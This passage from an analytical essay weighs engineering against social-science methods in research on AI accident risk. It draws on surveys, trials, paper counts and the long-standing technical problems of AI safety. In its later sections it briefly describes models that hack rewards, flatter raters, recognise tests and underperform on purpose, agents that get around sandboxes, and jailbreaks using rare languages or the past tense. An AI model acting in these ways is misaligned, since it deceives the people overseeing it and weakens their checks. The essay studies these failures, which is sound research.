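# Combining technical and social-science methods in research on AI accident risk

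## What AI accident risk is and who studies it

AI accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm that neither its developers nor its users intended. Fatal crashes of self-driving cars are the best-known examples, but the term also covers less visible harms, such as when a medical program steers patients away from care they need. Some researchers take an engineering approach and look for the causes and remedies of accidents in the model and its software, through training methods, tests and technical safeguards. Others take a social-science approach and study the people, organisations and institutions involved, through experiments, interviews, fieldwork, case studies or economic analysis. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on a survey of 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17, divides their work more finely into technical, sociotechnical,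 governance and normative research. "Sociotechnical" here means treating the technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system.

### Accidents and misuse

Machine-learning researchers mostly take their idea of an accident from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines it as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when people design an AI system badly. The designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only loosely worked out, and the system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. The paper's stock example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

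Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. The objective may have been right but impractical to check often, and the system extrapolated badly between checks. Or the system may have learned badly, from poor data or unsafe trial and error. They used this classification to identify five technical research problems. They also wanted to change public discussion of AI accidents, which then focused on superintelligent machines, because they thought it would be more precise if it addressed practical problems with existing techniques.

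Accidents are usually contrasted with misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. As examples of misuse, Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mention an adversary's drone swarms and governments that already use algorithms to discriminate by race or ideology. They set these cases aside and sort unintended failures into three categories, which they illustrate mostly with fictional scenarios modelled on real incidents.

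- A failure of robustness happens when unfamiliar inputs make a system malfunction. In one scenario a phone app for spotting skin cancer does very well in trials, but the developer ran those trials mainly on data from northern Europe, and the app misses cancers on dark skin.
- A failure of specification happens when the system pursues something subtly different from what people wanted. Navigation apps send drivers down empty side streets to avoid a blocked motorway, and the streets are empty because a wildfire is coming.
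- A failure of assurance happens when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Software that routes ambulances starts sending a whole city's calls to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice and do nothing, because the software's odd decisions have always turned out well before.

The ambulance scenario is partly about psychology, and so is the list of factors that Arnold and Toner expect to make accidents more likely or more severe: competitive pressure, complex systems whose parts depend on each other in obscure ways, operation too fast for a human to step in, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places at once, which repeats a single flaw everywhere. An engineer can measure speed and complexity, but competitive pressure is a different kind of factor, and their example of it involves no machine learning. Boeing developed and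 certified the 737 MAX airliner under extreme time pressure to compete with an Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger objects to the word "accident" for such cases in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He expects companies to deploy AI negligently, without accounting for the harm to everyone else, and argues that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better and in some cases did. He also objects to "misuse" because it implies malicious intent, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in the discussion under the post. He would classify most of the extreme risk from AI as structural risk, which arises from incentives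 and relations among actors.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that for a product on the market, "accident" does suggest that someone is to blame. People call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, he said, whereas "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but said that talk of accidents encourages the belief that developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them towards less care. Another participant, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island used the word in its title and assigned plenty of blame.

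Shah and Byrnes seem to have the better argument about the word "accident", although one commenter noted that road-safety specialists are giving it up for Krueger's reason. Krueger is right about the two-way split between accidents and misuse, and Byrnes agreed with him. Byrnes imagined a war between two countries, each with an advanced AI system that does what its generals ask, in which everyone dies in the crossfire. By his own definitions, this was neither an accident nor misuse.

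The exchange left unclear whether "unintended" harm means harm that nobody sought or harm that nobody foresaw. If it means unforeseen, a company's failure would not count if the company had been warned about it, which is perverse. It makes more sense to count any serious harm that nobody sought, foreseen or not, and to treat blame as a separate question.

### One wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI assistant to read patient records and draft medication orders. It drafts a healthy adult's antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys. A nurse near the end of a long shift, with other patients waiting, glances at the draft and approves it, and the patient is seriously harmed.

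- An engineer would ask why the model produced that dose. Did its training data include enough patients like this one? Does it give the same answer twice? Could a simple limit in the software have blocked the order? These are live questions: Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, in *User Beware*, found that freely available language models gave highly variable antibiotic doses for patients with kidney injury, often at odds with the published evidence.
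- A psychologist would want to know what was on the nurse's screen and how long she looked at it. How many correct drafts had she approved before this one? Did the confident wording put her off checking?
- An organisational sociologist would ask who decided how many patients one nurse should look after, whether anyone on the ward had caught a wrong dose before, and what happened to the person who reported it. Perhaps everyone there had long since stopped reading the drafts.
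- An economist would ask who pays for the error. If the hospital bought the assistant to save nurses' time, then careful checking eats up the saving, and the hospital has a reason not to insist on it. The vendor may have written a contract under which liability stops at the nurse.

These people work on different problems. The model needs retraining because it cannot dose kidney patients, and the ward's staffing has to be fixed separately.

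### Components and systems

The different questions reflect a disagreement about whether safety is a property of components or of systems. An engineer can measure a component property on one part by itself, such as the share of dosing questions a model answers correctly, whereas a system property exists only when the parts work together. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety "is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). Her discipline, system safety, treats accidents as failures to control a whole system. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she traces it to the aerospace engineers who built American ballistic missiles in the 1950s.

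The standard illustration is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Some of the software routines at fault had also run in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, where they hurt nobody because separate hardware, which the Therac-25 lacked, stopped the beam. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a similar problem with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added a subsystem that already worked well in a military tanker, and argued to regulators that this record was sufficient evidence. The 737 MAX version differed in ways that nobody explained to the pilots.

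An accident can happen even when no component fails. Suppose the laboratory's kidney results reach the patient's record two hours late, a delay everyone knows about. The hospital's assistant drafts the right dose for the record it received, and the nurse follows the approval procedure. Every part meets its specification, but the patient gets the wrong dose because the record lacked the latest kidney results.

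In AI, Kroll and colleagues count benchmark scores for "safety" or "alignment" as component properties, which are necessary for responsible design but cannot establish safety alone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, complain that the AI community assumes safety is a property of the model so completely that hardly anyone states it. Some engineers have reached a similar view. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concerns the structured arguments that engineers write to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It points out that prompts, connected tools and users' working habits all shape what a model does. A vendor may also update the model after the hospital has approved it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and suggests that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice may be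 to avoid general-purpose AI and use something simpler.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) sensibly replies that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. The two positions contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Leveson's claim is about where safety can be judged, while Cullen's is about where it is worth intervening. One can accept that only the ward as a whole is safe or unsafe and still think that improving the model is the quickest way to make the ward safer.

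### What each method can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which researchers run on a model alone. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they let researchers compare models on one scale, but they can badly mislead about how a system performs when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a language model or whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the group without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Models sometimes scored above 80% on matching exam questions while their users scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients in place of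 people did not predict the failures either.

Transcripts suggested part of the reason. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and a newer one may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out. Finding out would take another trial with real users.

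That study is an experiment. Random assignment lets experiments show causes, but their conditions are artificial. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. But there was no AI product, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong.

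Physicians' behavior in a simulation can differ greatly from their behavior at work. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, with errors in four of the replies. The physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real hospital pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. A simulation that gives every physician a draft cannot measure how many would have ignored it.

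Surveys reach more people than interviews or fieldwork but provide less detail. Clinicians in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted text on average, but the survey could not distinguish complacency from a sensible habit of checking only the risky passages. An interviewer can ask clinicians which it is, but hears only the reasons they remember and are willing to give. A fieldworker who spends months on a ward sees what people do, including shortcuts so common that nobody mentions them, but only on that ward and only while someone is watching. Researchers can also study written records. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found clinicians correcting names, test details and medication doses in AI drafts, but edits record only the errors people caught, and the hospital case involves an error they missed.

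Accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards to its causes, whatever they are. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare press coverage of two fatal crashes with the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, reporters concentrated on the algorithm, which had not identified a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The board also looked at the test driver, who had been distracted by her phone, and at her managers, who could have reviewed recordings of drivers' behaviour but rarely did. It criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the 2016 crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, the car's software failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The board attributed that crash partly to the driver's overreliance on the automation and the car's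 weak method of checking that he was paying attention.

Raji and Dobbe add that both products were in effect being tested in public, so everyone expected the software to make mistakes, and the main finding was that protection against those mistakes was inadequate. No benchmark of the vision software would have revealed this. An investigation can trace one death from the sensor to management decisions, but it starts only after the death and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the same lax supervision causes no injuries.

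## How far engineering dominates the research, and why

### What researchers publish

Most published research on AI safety consists of running tests on models. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives the most direct count. It covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Of those, 93.8% relied on automated metrics such as benchmark scores, 1.1% (about two dozen papers) included studies of people, 0.8% drew on systems in actual use and 0.4% audited a system. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training, while 28 papers were about governance and policy.

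Part of the imbalance arises because Silva and Oduro drew 97.5% of their papers from machine-learning and language conferences. A sociologist who had spent a year inside an AI company would be more likely to publish the results in a journal. Their definition of safety also covers only misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, and they class the reliability of narrower systems separately. Their count therefore leaves out much research on accidents, such as work on the vision software of self-driving cars. Their purpose was to show that safety research ignores harm to Black people, and they did not read the papers in full. When a second language model disagreed with the first, one of the two researchers checked the abstracts and upheld the first model's label in 73% of cases.

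These weaknesses would have to be enormous to hide a substantial body of social science at these conferences. Ethics papers in the same collection included human studies about ten times as often (10.5%), although a third of those papers came from ethics conferences, where such work fits better.

An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), suggests that the field is less narrow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large research databases in November 2023, followed up citations from 11 influential papers, and ended with 383 papers. They tested the common belief that AI safety is mainly about human extinction and found that it is not. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data and corrupted images, and the smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers on superintelligent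 machines. They also mapped which words occur together in titles and abstracts. The largest of four clusters concerned people and society, and included terms related to trust, accountability and health.

Researchers worry about a wide range of things, but their methods are much less varied. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review, the largest group consists of algorithms that researchers build and test on data, followed by simulations of artificial agents and then frameworks for evaluating systems. None of the review's categories consists of experiments on people or studies of organisations.

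But the review was very unlikely to find many of these, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe algorithms, and papers whose contribution was specific to one domain. A study of how nurses check an AI system's drug orders would probably have been excluded for both reasons. The review is good evidence that engineers write about trust and accountability, but it can't reliably show how many social scientists work in this area.

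In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for a divide between safety and ethics in co-authorship. They used keywords to label 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors from twelve conferences as safety, ethics or mixed. They then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

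They also stress how few people connect the two camps, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the ordinary shape of co-authorship networks, in which a few people write with many others. And 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, which weakens the claim of a schism.

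The divide between safety and ethics is different from the one between engineering and social science. In Silva and Oduro's count, 68.5% of ethics papers also relied on automated metrics. A computer scientist who designs a fairness constraint and another who designs a defence against attacks on a chatbot would be on opposite sides of the safety-ethics divide, although they work in much the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the dispute as largely about harms. Ethics researchers have long dealt with injustice and tangible damage, while safety researchers try to anticipate risks from capabilities that AI systems may develop. Roytburg and Miller measured a real separation between safety and ethics, but it overlaps only partly with the divide between methods.

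### What researchers value

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues asked researchers whether they avoid studying people because they think it useless or because they cannot afford it, which counts of papers cannot show. They recruited mainly among people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of the 93 who completed the survey, 32 did mainly technical research, 26 sociotechnical research (psychology, human-computer interaction and other social science), 25 governance (policy, law and economics) and 10 normative work (philosophy and ethics). The questions were about "human research", meaning research that collects data directly from people.

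Respondents rated how often they did various kinds of human research and how much they would like to do. In every discipline, they wanted to do more of every kind than they did. Sociotechnical researchers both did more and wanted to do more than technical or governance researchers. Overall, respondents preferred studies in real settings to laboratory studies, but had no clear preference between quantitative methods and interviews. It is easy to say in a survey that you would like to do more of something worthwhile, so the difference between what respondents did and what they wanted to do probably overstates how much more they would do with more time and money.

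A better test used four scenarios: programmers lose their skills because they rely on AI assistants; small languages die out; biased tools influence decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring; and AI causes human extinction. For each scenario, respondents rated the usefulness of several methods, some of which involved human data. For the loss of programming skills, the methods included a large computational benchmark and repeated tests of company employees. Bo and colleagues then modelled the difference between each person's ratings for methods that involved human data and those that didn't.

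- Sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points higher, on a five-point scale.
- This preference was 0.38 points smaller for low-risk scenarios and 0.33 points smaller for scenarios that lie in the future.
- It was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers (p = .017).
- It was 0.24 points smaller among governance researchers, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .084).

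Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers "undervalue" human methods, but their numbers support a milder claim. If 0.74 is the figure for a serious risk that people already face, as their description of the model implies, a technical researcher would still rate human methods 0.42 points higher for such a risk. For a serious future risk, the advantage falls to 0.09, which is almost nothing. These figures are sums of averages, not separate estimates for each scenario, but they suggest that technical researchers see value in studying people when the problem is a biased hiring tool and little value when it is extinction. A survey of opinions cannot settle whether they are wrong about extinction, because that depends on how much human studies can reveal about systems that do not exist yet.

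The difference in collaboration is clearer. Technical researchers reported working across areas less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did (adjusted p = .001 for both comparisons), even though 77 of the 93 respondents said they belonged to more than one area.

People who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are probably more open to other disciplines than most. Only seven respondents worked in industry, where a lot of safety research happens. The 17 interviewees had volunteered, and most already had some experience of human research. Bo and colleagues argue that their sample contains too few sceptics, so the true gap between disciplines is wider than it appears. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

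For accident risk, the survey's definition of human research matters more than its sample. The definition covers only research that collects data directly from people, so it excludes reconstructing a crash from company records or modelling liability as an economist would. Interviews with a company's staff would count, and one of the options for the extinction scenario was to interview teams that had deployed powerful AI systems. But the survey did not ask about research on organisations as such. It is therefore quite informative about the standing of psychology in this field, but tells us very little about that of sociology or economics.

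### Time and money

Researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues rated lack of time as the biggest of twelve barriers to doing human research. It scored an average of 2.6 on a scale from 0 (no impact on their ability to do such research) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
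| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Ethics compliance | 1.6 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

In the interviews, one researcher described a complete proposal for a study of people using AI, with methods from neuroscience and an estimated cost of $300,000. The study fell through when a major grant did. Another researcher put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Each figure is one person's estimate, which is too little evidence to treat the ratio as typical. Neuroscience is also at the expensive end of research on people, and a set of interviews costs far less.

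Speed may matter as much as cost. The interviewee who gave the lower figure described a colleague who runs large studies of people but wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a few months' work on them gives a good result. Another interviewee thought fieldwork might take ten times the investment for a smaller study. Developers also update models so often that a trial with real users may describe a product nobody uses any more, which is partly true of Bean and colleagues' trial of medical assistants.

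Bo and colleagues think funders make this worse by describing their programmes in technical terms, which puts people off before they apply. They name OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute, and say AI safety fellowships have the same bias. They do not break down grants or fellowships by discipline, so this part of the explanation is conjecture. Their interviewees also disagreed about it. One who reviews grant applications had seen promising movement towards sociotechnical work, and two others said their laboratories gave them enough money.

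Limited time and money can explain why there is little human research overall, but they explain less well why technical researchers do less of it than sociotechnical researchers. The survey found no significant difference between disciplines on any of the resource barriers.

### Training

The disciplines differed significantly on three barriers: uncertainty about how to run human studies, a preference for existing data, and difficulty with ethics rules. Technical researchers rated each barrier about twice as high as sociotechnical researchers did, or higher, but were no more likely to cite doubts about the usefulness of human studies. This looks more like unfamiliarity than contempt, although some interviewees were suspicious of particular methods. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate than quantitative ones".

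Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, makes the same diagnosis in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He argues that software engineers and computer scientists dominate the development of AI, so they understandably approach safety with the concepts and tools of their own disciplines. He adds that software has come to automate decisions across society mainly in the past 30 years, and that safety practices for a new technology have often taken decades to mature, so the field may simply be young. Dobbe offers no data for either point, but the survey gives some support to the first.

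Education could help keep engineering dominant. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) points out that universities offer courses on the social context of computing mostly to undergraduates, so the graduate students who do much of the research may never take one. A companion paper, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), describes how newcomers learn from textbooks, supervisors and journals which questions are in scope. Both papers are histories of ideas and don't measure what students learn.

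Engineers did not found the field alone, which is a difficulty for this explanation. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about machines that humans could no longer control. In their account, Amodei and colleagues turned those worries into a list of technical problems in 2016. According to Andrus and colleagues, AI research itself began with computer scientists, logicians and psychologists working together.

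How the questions were framed may therefore matter more than who first asked them. A central question in AI safety is whether a system's objective matches what people want, which researchers call value alignment. Andrus and colleagues describe how researchers used game theory to treat this as a calculation, in which a machine works out a person's preferences by watching what the person does. According to Dean and colleagues, this approach appeals to designers because the system will learn which human values are at stake in a hospital or a courtroom, so they do not have to settle that themselves. The social sciences do enter the field this way, but mostly as mathematical models of rational agents, which researchers can use without visiting the hospital.

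The survey cannot show that training causes the difference. People who would rather not deal with human subjects may choose machine learning in the first place, and some engineers would say they use technical methods because the problem is technical.

### A close community

Another explanation is that AI safety researchers mostly talk to one another. Its usual source is a 2023 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*. In Silva and Oduro's summary, the study describes researchers who share methods, many of their funders, and a commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks. This community grew up mainly outside universities and has its own terminology and canon of sources. Andrus and colleagues observe that forecasts of what AI will be able to do are common in AI safety research, and that some laboratories hold regular talks by invitation.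 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call two online forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, central platforms for some of the people involved.

A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that there was probably "some prejudice" among AI safety people, who think that much of the good research has not come from traditional academia. A community like this could easily overlook organisational sociology, which is published in journals its members do not read.

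There is decent evidence that the community exists, but its effect on methods is a guess. A close community could just as easily have favored philosophy or economics. Its forums carry plenty of non-technical argument, including Krueger's dispute with Shah over the word "accident". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left forum posts out of their review, and Silva and Oduro counted only conference papers, so both studies may make the community look more uniformly technical than it is. The forums seldom contain fieldwork, but the shortage of time and money is enough to explain that.

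### Supervisors and careers

Some of the students interviewed felt constrained by their supervisors or colleagues. One student's mentors opposed any work with human subjects. Another, whose adviser cared about improving benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. A third worked in a highly theoretical group and feared that if she studied people, her colleagues would think she was there only because she was a woman.

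In the survey, however, the effect on careers received the lowest average rating of all twelve barriers (0.93 out of 4), and worries about publication were rated nearly as low, at about 1. The stories and the ratings are compatible if the pressure is severe for a few junior researchers and slight for everyone else. The people whom supervisors discouraged most may also have already given up or left, and so not have been at the conference to take the survey. So far, though, only a handful of stories support career pressure as a general cause, and the survey, which provides the only numbers, is evidence against it.

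### Access to companies

The companies that build the most capable systems also decide who may study them. Dobbe points to a passage in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts, about the gap between what AI companies know about their systems and what governments and outside researchers know. This gap probably hinders outside social scientists more than outside engineers. An engineer at a university can test a model on the day of its release, but a sociologist who wants to see how the company decided the model was ready needs permission to attend the meetings. A company under competitive pressure has little reason to give it.

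Employees have access that outsiders lack, but interviewees told Bo and colleagues that companies and non-profit organisations lack formal ethics review, which makes it hard to run studies on people, especially risky ones. One interviewee, a manager at a non-profit, gets round this by paying for student fellowships at universities. Bo and colleagues also say that, until very recently, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI focused more on what their models can do than on how people use them. Bo and colleagues cite evidence that industry papers attract more citations than university papers, so the companies' choice of subject probably influences what other researchers study.

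Control of access therefore probably favours engineering, but nobody has measured how much. Measuring it would require a record of the studies that social scientists proposed to companies and the answers they received. Control of access also matters less for some questions. A psychologist needs only the hospital's consent to study how nurses use an AI assistant, while research on how a developer makes its safety decisions depends almost entirely on the developer.

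## The case for putting engineering first

Training, money and access may explain why engineers dominate the research, but engineers could still be right to begin with technical work. Amodei and colleagues gave the basic reason in 2016, arguing that bad objectives have general causes that affect quite different systems, and don't just result from a designer's carelessness. If so, researchers can study those causes and find remedies that work across systems.

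### Five problems, ten years on

The office-cleaning robot and its broken vase illustrate the problem of side effects. If the designer rewards the robot only for its task, it loses no reward by breaking things. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need penalties for damaged walls, short-circuited sockets and everything else the robot might ruin. With a general penalty for any change to the room, the robot would also try to stop other people from changing it. Developers can now at least describe common-sense limits in words. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies write documents specifying how a model should behave. Getting the model to follow the document in every situation is still difficult.

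Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the job. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. Designers usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward something that normally goes with it. A robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but one rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2016 most research on reward hacking was theoretical. By 2026 reward hacking had become a practical nuisance, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in their evaluations more often.

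The third problem is that careful oversight takes too much time. Someone could judge the robot's work properly by inspecting the office for a few hours, but not for every training example. Developers therefore use a quicker signal, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may hide the dirt under a rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments with Atari games in which the system rarely sees its score. Companies now face the same difficulty when they train language models to produce answers that human raters like. Raters make mistakes and enjoy agreement, so the models learn to flatter them. A hard medical answer can take even a doctor a long time to check, and Bengio and colleagues say that methods for helping people with such checks have limited reliability. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the AI company Anthropic applies the 2016 paper's term for this problem, "scalable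 oversight", to aligning models that are smarter than people.

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot foresee. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Safe exploration was probably the most studied of the five problems in 2016. Programmers could give a robot helicopter a fixed rule to climb whenever it came too near the ground, but nobody could list every way in which a system running a power grid might fail. One protection for today's AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can affect. A sandbox works only if the agent cannot get around those limits, and it does not help with tasks the agent must do outside it.

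Finally, a system may meet inputs unlike those in its training. A cleaning robot trained in a factory might use chemicals too harsh for an office, or try to wash a dog. This is dangerous because such systems are often confident when they are wrong, so nobody checks. A language model's safety training can fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data or puts a harmful request in the past tense. Developers collect such failures and train the model to resist them, but attackers find new ones. Companies' own figures show that one type of attack succeeded less often between May 2024 and August 2025, though still at a fairly high rate.

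All five problems remain, but researchers can now measure most of them on real products. The agenda has also widened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a long chapter on specifying, building and verifying systems, which is close to the 2016 programme, but its chapter on risk assessment includes system safety and effects on society.

### Reading the model

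One argument for putting engineering first concerns what an organisation needs to know:

1. An organisation can manage a hazardous system only if it can tell what state the system is in.
2. Nobody can reliably tell this about an advanced AI model.
3. Only technical research can change that.

Therefore technical research has to come before good management.

The second premise is well supported. What a large model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, so researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Bengio and colleagues warn that the available techniques for looking inside a model rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances about AI. Bengio and colleagues add that this makes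 it harder to design oversight, set standards for testing and assign liability, which supports the case for putting engineering first.

The first premise is too strong, however. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see its effects on patients. An engineer can reply that aspirin acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. Some AI models can distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested. A better premise is that an organisation must be able either to understand how a system works internally or to predict its behaviour from tests, and at present it can do neither very well.

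Even then, an organisation can manage a system it does not understand. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a danger threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Assuming the worst is crude and expensive, and a company under pressure may not keep doing it, but it lets the organisation act before the science is ready.

### One repair for every copy

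The argument from scale is that an hour spent correcting a model should prevent more accidents than an hour spent retraining a hospital's nurses, which improves only that hospital. A small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and many other fields, so a correction to one model can reach every application that uses it. If the developer of the hospital assistant taught it to check kidney function before drafting a dose, every hospital using it would get the improvement with the next update, without nurses having to change their habits.

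But faults spread in the same way, and so do repairs with unnoticed side effects. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have missed these errors and released the worse model to every user.

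A developer also cannot update every copy of a model. Once people can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Updating the model will not fix problems outside it either, such as the laboratory sending kidney results late. The argument from scale is a good one for faults in the model, but it is also a reason to be sure a repair works before releasing it, which may require a trial with nurses.

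### Quick experiments

Engineers can also argue that their research advances faster. Researchers make progress by testing an idea, finding out whether it worked and trying again. Each round can take hours with an AI model but may take years in a study of an organisation, so the same money should buy more progress in engineering.

The best recent evidence is an experiment in which AI agents did the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built the agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten alignment failures to reduce, one at a time. These included deception, flattery, made-up claims, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed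 a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.70 on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one benchmark does not improve. They never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

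According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The variety of tests mattered, because when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

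Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years' experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. This makes the study a poor test of who has better ideas, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. It does support the argument from feedback, because the agents' great advantage was being able to find out what worked. The agents also cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

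In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent was optimising for Petri audits and Petri also supplied the final score. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already used an automated agent to reduce flattery, political bias and some disguised attacks in *A3*, also through Anthropic's fellowship programme.

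### What the scores leave out

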